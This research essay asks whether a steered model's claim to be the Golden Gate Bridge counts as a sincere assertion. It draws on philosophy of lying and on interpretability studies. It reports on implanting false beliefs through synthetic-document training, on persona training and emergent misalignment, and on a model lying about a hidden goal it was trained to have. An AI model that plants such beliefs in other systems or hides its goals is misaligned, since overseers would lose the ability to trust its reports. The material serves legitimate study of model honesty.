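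Indirect evidence suggests that later layers do use features to draw inferences. Templeton and colleagues gave the unsteered model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off features one at a time to see which ones contributed to the answer "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". The most important included features for Bryant, California, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, the Lakers feature still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. A feature that only favoured certain words would be less likely to matter in one sentence and much less in the other.

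This makes misreading plausible, since a false feature could enter a chain of inference the same way a true one does. But Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked", and switching off an active feature is a much milder change than holding an inactive one at several times its maximum activation.

Testing whether the error persists after steering stops is more complicated because there are two ways to stop steering. If the model rereads the whole prompt without the clamp, its calculations return to normal, so both explanations predict that the error will disappear (provided the earlier false answer isn't still in the prompt). Clamping only the program's tokens, not the question or reply, is more informative. The model would then write its answer without any direct push towards particular words, but attention could still carry over a wrong account of the program.

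In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues add their vectors at every position after the user's prompt, which leaves the model's processing of the prompt unchanged. One of their vectors is built from the difference between factual and hallucinated answers. If a model steered this way still gave the sum of two numbers when asked for their product, the altered processing would have to begin in the reply.

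Turner and colleagues added their vectors at only a few positions near the start of the text, and GPT-2-XL continued the conspiracy theory well beyond them. However, the text already contained the words "secret CIA prison" by then, and those words might have been enough on their own to keep the theory going.

### Which explanation fits the bridge claim

The model's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge looks more like word bias than its answer about the multiplication program does. "Golden Gate Bridge" is the name of the clamped concept, and it fits easily into an answer about physical form. Since 3 isn't a name for addition, the simplest explanation for that answer is that the model added the inputs, although the choice of 1 and 2 leaves some doubt.

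The model may still have misread the question, though in a different sense. The clamp applied to the user's question, including the word "your", as well as to the reply, so the later layers might have processed the question as one addressed to the bridge. Clamping only the reply would test this.

Alternatively, the clamp might have disturbed the model's account of itself. Templeton and colleagues looked for features that were active when they asked the model how it felt or what it was like to be it, and excluded those that were also active for a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts, being trapped and employees in service jobs. This suggests that the model draws on a range of learned concepts when it answers questions about itself, though they warn that it doesn't show that the model has any of the corresponding qualities. An artificially strong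 bridge feature could distort those answers even if the model had no text to misread.

Follow-up questions would help to decide between these possibilities if the answers didn't rely on words associated with bridges. Researchers could ask whether a person could stand on the speaker and whether the speaker could be copied onto another computer. The answers should be yes and then no for a bridge, but no and then yes for an AI model, and neither word has much to do with bridges. Asking what the speaker is made of would reveal little, because a bridge feature probably favours the word "steel" anyway. Researchers could combine the answers with truth probes, which are classifiers that try to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. If the clamped model consistently gave the answers expected of a bridge, even when the clamp was applied only to the original question,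 word bias would no longer be a good explanation of its claim.

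## What makes a false statement sincere

A person who says something false may be mistaken, lying, joking or reading from a card, and you can't tell which from the words alone. The same is true of "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Misreading and word bias would explain how the clamp produced that sentence, but whether it was sincere depends on what the model was doing and what the model took to be true at the time.

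### Sincerity and its neighbours

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams treated accuracy and sincerity as separate virtues. According to the review of his *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accuracy means weighing the evidence carefully before accepting a belief, and sincerity means telling others what one believes. A person who gets the wrong time from a stopped clock and repeats it to others is sincere, because they believe it. A speaker can therefore meet both conditions for sincerity, putting a claim forward as true and taking it to be true, even when the claim is false.

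A liar presents as true something he believes is false. On the traditional definition, which goes back to Augustine, he must also intend to deceive his listener, and some philosophers add that the statement must actually be false. Andreas Stokke rejects that last condition, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Lying and Insincerity*. Suppose a man believes his bank account is full but tells a creditor it's empty. On Stokke's view, he has lied even if a thief emptied the account that morning.

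Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is just as controversial. Krstić (2021) describes a Pinocchio who lies to the police to help them, without wanting to mislead them about anything, and concludes that someone who asserts what they believe is false is lying.

A car salesman who calls every car "the most reliable on the lot" may have no belief about whether that's true, because he has never checked and doesn't care. Philosophers call this indifference to truth "bullshit". The stock chatbot apologies described in *Beyond bullshit* come close to it, since the same apology could follow any error.

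An actor who says on stage that he has murdered the king is neither lying nor mistaken, because he isn't telling the audience anything about himself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists fiction, role play, jokes, metaphor and plain error as ways of saying something false without lying. Plain error differs from the others because a person who makes an honest mistake does assert something.

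Repeating a script isn't asserting either, and one way to check is to add "but I don't believe it". In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something vouches for believing it, and the second half takes that back. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Her words make sense because she wasn't vouching for the line when she read it aloud.

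### The argument that the bridge claim is sincere

The case for calling the clamped model's claim sincere has four premises.

1. The model asserts that it is the Golden Gate Bridge.
2. At that moment, it does not represent the claim as false.
3. It has no aim to mislead.
4. It represents the claim as true.

The premise that the model doesn't aim to mislead is the easiest to accept, because nobody gave the model a reason to deceive and its reply shows no sign of one. But if Krstić is right that a speaker can lie without wanting to deceive anyone, the model could still be lying, so the argument needs Premise 2 to rule that out.

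Premises 2 and 3 together are not enough to show that a statement is sincere. A talking doll that says "I'm hungry" doesn't represent its claim as false and has no aim to mislead, but nobody would call it sincere. The doll also doesn't represent its claim as true, which is the condition in premise 4. If p is the claim and B(p) means that the speaker represents p as true, then premise 2 is ¬B(¬p) and premise 4 is B(p), and neither implies the other.

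| Represents p as true | Represents p as false | If the speaker asserts p |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Sincere |
| No | Yes | Insincere |
| No | No | Neither, as with the salesman |
| Yes | Yes | In conflict |

A clamped model could plausibly fit the bottom row, because the clamp may leave its representation of "I am an AI model" active.

Moore's sentence also helps explain why the absence of disbelief isn't enough. "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't" is absurd, but so is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." A speaker who asserts something therefore vouches for believing it, and the salesman lacks that belief even though he says nothing he thinks is false. Premise 4 is the hard one because it requires the model to have a positive state with the right content, which the reply alone can't establish.

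Sincerity also depends on which of the speaker's states count. Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity* treats insincerity as dependent on conscious attitudes, not deeper motives. Unnsteinsson, in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that unconscious states can also determine whether an utterance is sincere. Nobody has established that a language model has conscious attitudes, but a roughly similar question arises for Claude. While the clamp is on, Claude's weights still encode the fact that it is an AI model. If only states active during the reply count, that fact is irrelevant unless the model draws on it. If dormant information counts too, the bridge claim might be insincere even though no active state contradicted it. The words "at that moment" in premise 2 limit the test to active states. This seems reasonable, since a man who has forgotten an appointment isn't lying when he says he is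 free.

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a pragmatic view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behavior. A rival view requires some internal structure that corresponds to the proposition. A single reply about physical form can't establish a belief on either view without further experiments, because it gives observers almost nothing to predict and leaves the internal structure unexamined.

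### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Many philosophers would reject Premise 1. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the most radical case against it in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They point out that "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and that the speaker's intention settles which. They extend this argument to all words. Any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a string means something only if the speaker intends one convention over another. They argue that language models have no such intentions, and that their output therefore has no literal meaning and contains no assertions.

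Their argument applies easily to the model's claim to be a bridge, because "I" needs a referent. It could refer to the network, the Assistant character or an imagined talking bridge. If only a speaker's intention can determine which of these "I" refers to, and there is no such intention, then the model hasn't said anything false about itself.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think this requires too much for a sentence to have meaning. They argue that the ordinary conventions of English give a chatbot's sentences their meaning, whether or not the chatbot has a mind. In one conversation they discuss, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines that she had never written. Anyone who complains that these statements were false has to grant that they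 meant something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to explain why meaningless output would seem meaningful and even be useful, but Stone and Stojnić can take the complaint literally, which seems better.

Stone and Stojnić set aside the question of whether Claude means what its sentences mean. Their account implies that "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is false, but not that anyone asserted it. Similarly, a person who says "Tuesday" by a slip of the tongue when they meant Thursday produces a meaningful sentence that doesn't express their thought.

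Other objections accept that a model's output has meaning but deny that it is an assertion. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". He didn't think the machines he was considering decided anything in that sense. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanctions from the agents it deals with. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second.

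Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker can assert something only if losing credibility is bad for that speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility, and it responds to their feedback, but it still doesn't assert the temperature, because being distrusted does it no harm. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are different, since they doubt that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

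Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the ethics of conversation. In the best cases, human assertion passes on knowledge because the speaker cooperates with the listener. Cooperation requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the listener's goal properly into account and act accordingly. Anyone who receives such respect owes it in return. Almotahari argues that people don't owe it to present-day language models, so the models can't have it and therefore can't assert anything. Readers who think people might owe a chatbot such respect will reject that step. Almotahari concedes that his narrow use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology.

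On the other side, Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the gate number either way, and for the same reason. The comparison is persuasive as an account of how listeners get information, but it does little to explain sincerity, because a loudspeaker has no view about the gate.

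In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) offer better evidence because it concerns the speaker. Developers fine-tune chatbots to be informative, and people keep using them because they often are. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and making up stories, which is why people don't object to a false statement in a story. They also defend, explain and sometimes retract what they have said, much as asserters do.

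Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They compare chatbots to toddlers, who may answer "zoo!" when asked what they did today. A toddler only partly understands the words, the listener's mind and the rules of conversation, and it would be odd to insist on a precise day when the child first asserts something. Chatbots have a different mix of abilities, but they too may have some of what assertion requires.

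Two other compromises work less well for Claude's claim to be a bridge. One treats a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for somebody else. But Anthropic never endorsed the claim, so the model could not have made it on anyone's behalf. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also finds the proxy view inadequate and thinks responsibility fits the chatbot itself best. That leaves a choice between denying that machines speak and widening the notion of responsibility. The other compromise, from Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), is that users play a game of make-believe in which the outputs have meaning. Williams and Bayne object that the only real difference between a chatbot and a calculator would then be that the chatbot makes a better prop.

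Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence on how well models grasp the rules of assertion. They asked 12 models whether a character called Robin made sense when she said things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models mostly recognised that this was odd. Among models that reasoned before answering, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when Robin was reading the first half from her worksheet, compared with 6 points for an ordinary coherent sentence. So the models' judgments depended on whether Robin was speaking for herself, as well as on the wording.

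But the models didn't apply this knowledge well when judging who might make a given statement. Zheng and colleagues described a speaker whose evidence supports p but who believes the opposite, and asked the models what such a speaker could say. The models answered that the speaker could only deny p. Yet when asked who might say "p, but I don't believe that", they included that same speaker. Some families of models also named Moore in at least 89% of their reasoning traces, which suggests that they were recalling the paradox from their training. These results fit the idea of a partial grasp, although the questions were about Robin and not about the models' own claims. Researchers could test this more directly by asking a clamped model that claims to be a bridge whether it would add "but I don't believe that I am".

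Premise 1 is plausible if "asserts" means proto-assertion. The arguments about sanctions and respect may show that a chatbot can't be fully accountable for its words, but it can still present something as fact, and we can ask whether its internal state matches what it says. Clamping also doesn't obviously take away the function of describing things correctly. We can call a stopped clock wrong because it still has the function of telling the time.

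Word bias is a bigger threat to the premise. If the clamp only forced the bridge's name into the reply, the result would be more like a verbal tic than a statement, and there would be no assertion to call sincere. Evidence of misreading would therefore support premise 1 as well as premise 4.

### A working definition of a knowing falsehood

Researchers who build lie detectors need a working definition before philosophers agree on one. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use a narrower notion, the knowing falsehood, which leaves out any intention to deceive. A model M states a knowing falsehood if its final response asserts a statement s that it believes to be false, given the context C preceding the response. They write this belief as Bel(¬s | C), with the model as a subscript. As with Stokke's definition of lying, the statement may be true.

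They attribute a belief to a model if it meets any one of three criteria.

1. Contextual evidence. The context clearly supports the belief, as when the model has just received a search result that states it.
2. Neutral elicitation. The context contains some pressure that the model's training would lead it to give in to, and with that pressure removed the model very probably states the belief.
3. Training-instilled belief. The model performs well on training text that it could predict well only by internalising the belief.

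Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote these criteria to label ordinary transcripts, and they are harder to apply to a clamped model. When s is "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", the claim is a knowing falsehood if the model believes that it is not the bridge. The published exchange includes no information about what the model is, so the contextual criterion doesn't apply. It could apply in a longer conversation like riceissa's, where the model had already said that it was Claude.

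Neutral elicitation doesn't apply either, because the clamp is not part of the context. Counting the clamp as a pressure would make the criterion too broad. The model calls itself an AI without the clamp, so its false claim would count as a knowing falsehood, but so would the answer of 3 for a product of 1 and 2, and almost any other mistake caused by interfering with a system that normally gets the answer right. For example, a drugged witness who misidentified a face would count as a liar because he would have recognised it sober.

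Under the training criterion, whether the bridge claim is a knowing falsehood depends on what counts as the model, M. Anthropic trained Claude to describe itself as an AI model. If M is the set of weights, it did well on that training text, so the criterion applies, and one criterion is enough to make the claim a knowing falsehood. If M is the whole system with the clamp running, it would probably predict the same text badly, and the criterion would not apply. The definition was not meant to settle what counts as M, and it usually doesn't need to, because a model normally runs the way it ran in training.

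*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of model honesty, would probably lead to the opposite conclusion. It defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't pressured to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. "What is your physical form?" is a neutral question. If the clamped model also gave a bridge's answers to related questions, it would count as believing that it was the bridge, and its claim would be honest but inaccurate. However, the clamp would affect both the claim and the answers used to measure the belief. A clamp strong enough to force the same kind of answer every time would make the model look honest whatever it represented internally, so agreement between its answers alone can't establish premise 4.

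### The same words from three speakers

The same statement can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although one had been trained to have it. Without the reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe on the models' activations separated the lies from the honest denials almost perfectly.

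Three hypothetical copies of a language model all say "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The first, the actor, has a system prompt with instructions to play the bridge. The second, the clamped model, has no such prompt, only the clamp on its bridge feature. The third has neither a prompt nor a clamp, but its developers trained it further on thousands of invented articles that describe this model as the bridge, until it absorbed their content.

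| Premise | Actor | Clamped model | Model trained on false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserts the claim | No, it is performing | Weakly, unless the clamp only forced the words | Weakly |
| 2. Doesn't represent it as false | Probably fails | Uncertain | Holds if the new belief replaced the old one |
| 3. No aim to mislead | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 4. Represents it as true | No | Unknown | Yes, by stipulation |

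Premise 1 separates the actor from the other two. The actor may well represent the claim as false, but that doesn't make it insincere, because it isn't presenting the claim as true outside the performance. A user who never sees the system prompt might still be misled, and the responsibility would then lie mainly with whoever wrote the prompt.

Premise 4 distinguishes the clamped model from the one trained on false documents. The model trained on false documents meets the training criterion for the false belief itself, so if any language model can make a sincere false claim about what it is, this one does. The clamped model uses the same words and seems just as free of guile, but its training taught it the opposite. Its claim would be sincere only if the clamp, while it was on, created a representation of the model as a bridge and the model used that representation in answering.

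## Whether the model represents the false claim as true

A clamp affects whatever a model says about its own beliefs, so researchers can look at the model's activations instead. But they first need to know what would count as a belief in those activations.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag, along with other information, to determine what it writes. They propose four standards that such a representation can meet to varying degrees.

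Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. The reasoning is that beliefs are only worth attributing to a language model if they help explain why it performs so well. This requirement still allows false beliefs, since tags that are right about thousands of other things can be wrong about one claim, such as "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

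Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with each other. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its tag. A clamped model that tagged both "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and "I am a computer program" as true would do badly on this standard.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading the tags to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This is partly a practical requirement, because researchers can't do much with a representation they have to find again for every topic. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against uniformity from experiments by Marks and Tegmark, in which the direction that separated true from false statements seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

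The use requirement is that the model draws on the tags when it produces its output. Researchers can check this by changing a tag and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper out into the rain. If it recommends the newspaper after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

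A clamp's effects can end as soon as the researcher removes it. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards allow a belief that lasts for only one reply, because they apply at a single moment. It may seem odd to call something so brief a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, but they note that philosophers accept such requirements less widely.

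### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that tries to read these tags. To build one, researchers run a model on statements that they know to be true or false and record the residual stream at the last token of each. If h is one of these vectors, they look for a direction w and an offset b that make the following probability high for true statements and low for false ones:

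p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Fitting the probe therefore gives an estimate of a "truth direction", w. Researchers can then use w to score any new statement, including one the model would deny if asked.

Anything that goes along with truth in the training statements can end up in w. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. They had also tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

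Researchers can easily add negations to the training statements, but other properties that coincide with truth are harder to remove. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) suggests that probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. A high probe score for a bridge claim could therefore mean only that the clamp had made the sentence more likely.

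### Belief-depth tests

Belief-depth tests mainly measure behaviour. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model applies a claim in related tasks and maintains it under pressure, then uses probes to check whether the model represents the claim the way it represents true claims.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the behavioural part. In their challenge test, they write the false claim into the conversation as the model's earlier reply and ask, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second language model judges whether the model tested stands by the claim. In their generalization test, the model answers a further question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true.

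Models also differ in how easily they back down. One Llama model in the study defended ordinary true statements only 35% of the time, which doesn't necessarily mean that it disbelieved the rest. A defence rate is therefore most informative when compared with the rate for a matched set of statements.

### What a model represents while it plays Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues used these tests to check whether a model playing a historical character takes on the character's beliefs. Ten of their 15 personas were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They ran their main tests on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key ones on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

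For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. All of these statements are false today, so their truth can't explain any difference between the two sets.

The lightest methods of giving the model a persona were a system prompt and a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. A heavier method was fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The heaviest was Open Character Training, which starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that follow this description over its usual answers, and then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

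Models with emergent misalignment served as a comparison. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

When given a persona, Llama almost always made false claims about its identity. When asked about things like its name and birthplace, it answered as the character every time with a system prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning.

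#### Why the probes needed retraining

Fine-tuning can rotate a model's truth direction. A probe trained on the original model still uses the old direction, so its scores can shift even if the fine-tuned model separates true statements from false ones as before. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was about 0.58, or roughly 55 degrees, between the probes for the original Llama and the misaligned one. It averaged 0.40 for character training and 0.82 for fine-tuning on in-character answers.

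Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for every model whose weights had changed. Prompts leave the weights alone, so for those they kept the original probe. To compare models, they converted each raw score s to a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

F is the model's average score for false statements and T its average for true ones, so 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one. A retrained probe might detect a property other than truth that also separates the true training statements from the false ones. As a check, scoring the misaligned models with the original probes showed equal or larger increases.

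#### Results

The table gives the main results for Llama.

| Training | Change in calibrated score of falsehoods | Defended when challenged | Used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow training that causes broad misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers barely changed what the model represented as true. The probe's average score for falsehoods that the personas would have accepted rose by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting score was probably that high in part because people once found these falsehoods plausible and the probe responds to plausibility. Truths that the personas would have accepted scored 0.86.

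The behavioural results agree. The fine-tuned model defended its persona's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for truths the persona accepted and 0.5% for the matched falsehoods. It often took back a false claim while staying in character, so the low rate isn't only due to the model dropping the persona when challenged.

Character training had a deeper effect, although the +0.124 figure is hard to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it in one place as a change in score and in another as a gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. They also found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at that layer when the statements were in chat format. At layer 56, such a probe ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time, and the gap was +0.201 and positive for all 15 personas. The layer 56 result therefore seems to be safer evidence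 of a shift. The character-trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

The figures for the misaligned model come from different sets of statements. The +0.28 is only for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. The 56% is for 390 statements in 13 categories, including neutral ones whose probe scores hardly moved. Even so, the difference from role-play is large, and it remained when the researchers gave character-trained and misaligned models the same amount of training.

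The probe results were in the same order in Qwen, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15. Probe scores also predicted, but only weakly, which claims the fine-tuned Llama would defend. The defence rate was about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% for those scoring one standard deviation above.

So a model can say that it is Charles Darwin and still represent Darwin's mistaken beliefs as false. This makes a fluent identity claim weaker evidence that the model's beliefs have changed. But the probes scored statements about topics such as the aether, not the sentence "I am Charles Darwin", so the study doesn't show whether the model represented that sentence as true.

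### Facts implanted by training

In the last section, we assumed that a model trained on thousands of articles describing it as the bridge would come to believe them. Slocum and colleagues tested how well this kind of training works for ordinary facts. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 documents written as though it were true, mixed in as many ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, with persuasive system prompts and a form of weight editing.

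The study implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility in language models through weight editing, prompting, or training on documents. Weight editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often dropped them under pressure. Document-trained models mostly maintained the false facts, even when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also maintained them through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Giving a document-trained Qwen model more time to reason made little difference.

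Standard truth probes classified the statements implanted by prompting and by document training as true, except for the most implausible ones, and classified the facts they replaced as false. Yet the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A standard probe could likewise classify a clamped model's false claim as true even if the model didn't believe it deeply.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, and trained probes to find any direction that would separate false from true. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, all of which concerned recent events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probes picked out, because the probes may have been detecting the style of the training documents. They relied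 partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

#### Obvious falsehoods

Training was least reliable for what Slocum and colleagues call egregious facts, which contradict basic knowledge. One model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the claim as false when asked to critique a text that made it. Whether the model believed the law seems to depend on what it was asked to do.

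"I am the Golden Gate Bridge" seems more like the gravity law than the cake temperature, because it contradicts much of what a model has learned about bridges, computers and itself. A model trained on false documents about its identity might therefore end up with conflicting beliefs instead of the consistent false belief that the last section assumed. But the study implanted facts about the world, and a model's beliefs about itself might be easier or harder to change.

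#### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every training document saying that it was false. This weakened the model's belief in egregious false facts but made surprisingly little difference to plausible ones. They then trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend that they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer showed the false beliefs.

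When the same instruction was attached to ordinary documents, training still implanted some of the more plausible facts. Only the conversational version prevented the model from believing any of the facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs what the model learns into role-play rather than its ordinary truthful answers. They did not test this mechanism directly, but the result shows that a model can be trained to assert something many times without coming to believe it.

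#### Mentioning a fact without believing it more

Another side effect was that, without precautions, document-trained models mentioned their implanted fact in conversations that had little to do with it, much as the clamped Claude brought up the bridge. When told that they had recently learned something false and asked to identify it, they sometimes named the implanted fact, but they did so about as often when told that they had learned something true.

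Slocum and colleagues reduced these stray mentions by mixing in web text and marking the synthetic documents with a prefix. This had little effect on how deeply the models believed the fact. Evidently, a model can become less likely to bring up a concept without much change in how firmly it believes a claim about it. The toll recommendations and foggy love stories are therefore poor evidence about what the clamped Claude believed.

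### False facts in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then gave it facts it hadn't been trained on.

A reply counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the share of such replies rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. One trained model, given the false statement that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, claimed to remember this and used it to work out the company's age.

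The original model also went along with many of the tagged facts, but it nearly always said where they came from, a bit like the pupil reading from her worksheet. This measure would be less useful for a clamped model, which has no text to cite and so would pass whether or not it believed the claim.

The trained model's beliefs were also fairly shallow. In one test, it still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, though models trained on a single fact resisted rebuttal better. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt raised the figure to 55%, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward may only teach a model to stop naming its source. In a larger 27-billion-parameter model, the strict belief rate stayed at 20% or below because the model usually cited the prompt when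 it acted on a fact.

They used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation partway through the model into the words it makes more likely in the output. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after reading a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per layer, against 0.007 for a true fact. After training, the averages were 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result. This addresses the worry that led Sturgeon and colleagues to retrain their probes.

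This looks like strong evidence that the model didn't represent the facts as false. But that would support only the second premise of the four-premise argument, not the fourth, because a model that represented them as neither true nor false would give the same reading. Training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so some of the drop probably reflects a weaker response to falsehoods in general.

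Sutradhar and Roger also gave models false facts about the models' own situation, such as that a test scenario was a real deployment. They measured only behaviour for these facts and decline to say that the models believed them, because a model could act on such a fact just by going along with what it was told. The same problem applies to false claims about what the model is.

### How to test a clamped identity

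The four papers contain no truth probe or belief-depth test on a clamped identity claim, and Anthropic's accounts of the bridge feature don't report one either. Whether the clamped Claude represented its claim as true is therefore unknown.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose Eiffel Tower feature is already known from the earlier steering experiments. They would score claims like "I am the Eiffel Tower" and "I am an AI model" with and without the clamp. The claims should go in the model's own turn, because in the user's turn "I" would refer to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, which is fine for a claim about the aether.

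#### The trap

The clamp could change the probe's reading without changing what the model takes to be true. The probe's raw score is w · h + b, and clamping moves h along the feature's direction d. At the clamped layer, the raw score of every statement therefore changes by

(α − f) · (w · d)

where α is the clamped value and f is the feature's natural value at that token. Unless w and d are exactly perpendicular, this is not zero.

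Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe direction w and the feature direction d both have length one and a cosine of 0.1, that the clamp raises the feature by 8, and that true and false statements differ by 4 on the probe's raw scale. The clamp would then add 0.8 to the raw score, or 0.2 on the calibrated scale, which is four times the effect of fine-tuning Llama on in-character answers. It would also raise the score of "Paris is in Spain" by the same amount.

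A comparison with unrelated falsehoods would catch most of this, but not all. The feature is already active at the words "Eiffel Tower", so the clamp adds less there than at other words. Scoring the statement at a later token, or adding a constant vector instead of clamping, would make the comparison fairer. Researchers could also remove the part of w that lies along d:

w′ = w − ((w · d) / (d · d)) · d

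The vector then has no direct effect on the score at that layer. But later layers can still turn it into something the probe detects, so the researchers should also retrain the probe on clamped activations and check that it separates ordinary truths from falsehoods. If it can't, the clamp has damaged either the representation or the researchers' ability to read it, and the score for the identity claim means very little.

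Researchers could avoid the direct effect altogether by clamping only the user's question, as in the test suggested earlier for the multiplication program, and reading the probe during the reply. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not make the identity claim under this weaker clamp.

#### Comparisons and behaviour

A useful measure is how much more the clamp raises the score for "I am the Eiffel Tower" than for "I am the Colosseum". The same comparison for "My neighbour is the Eiffel Tower" and "My neighbour is the Colosseum" would show whether the clamp simply makes sentences about the tower look true. If the neighbour's score rises as much as the model's own, the effect is not specific to the model's identity.

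The experiment also needs other versions of the model. One should have a system prompt telling it to play the tower, another should be trained on documents that describe it as the tower, and a third should be steered with equal strength in a random direction. The document-trained version matters most. If it passes the belief-depth tests but the probe finds nothing, the probe probably can't detect beliefs about identity, and a negative result for the clamped model would be uninformative.

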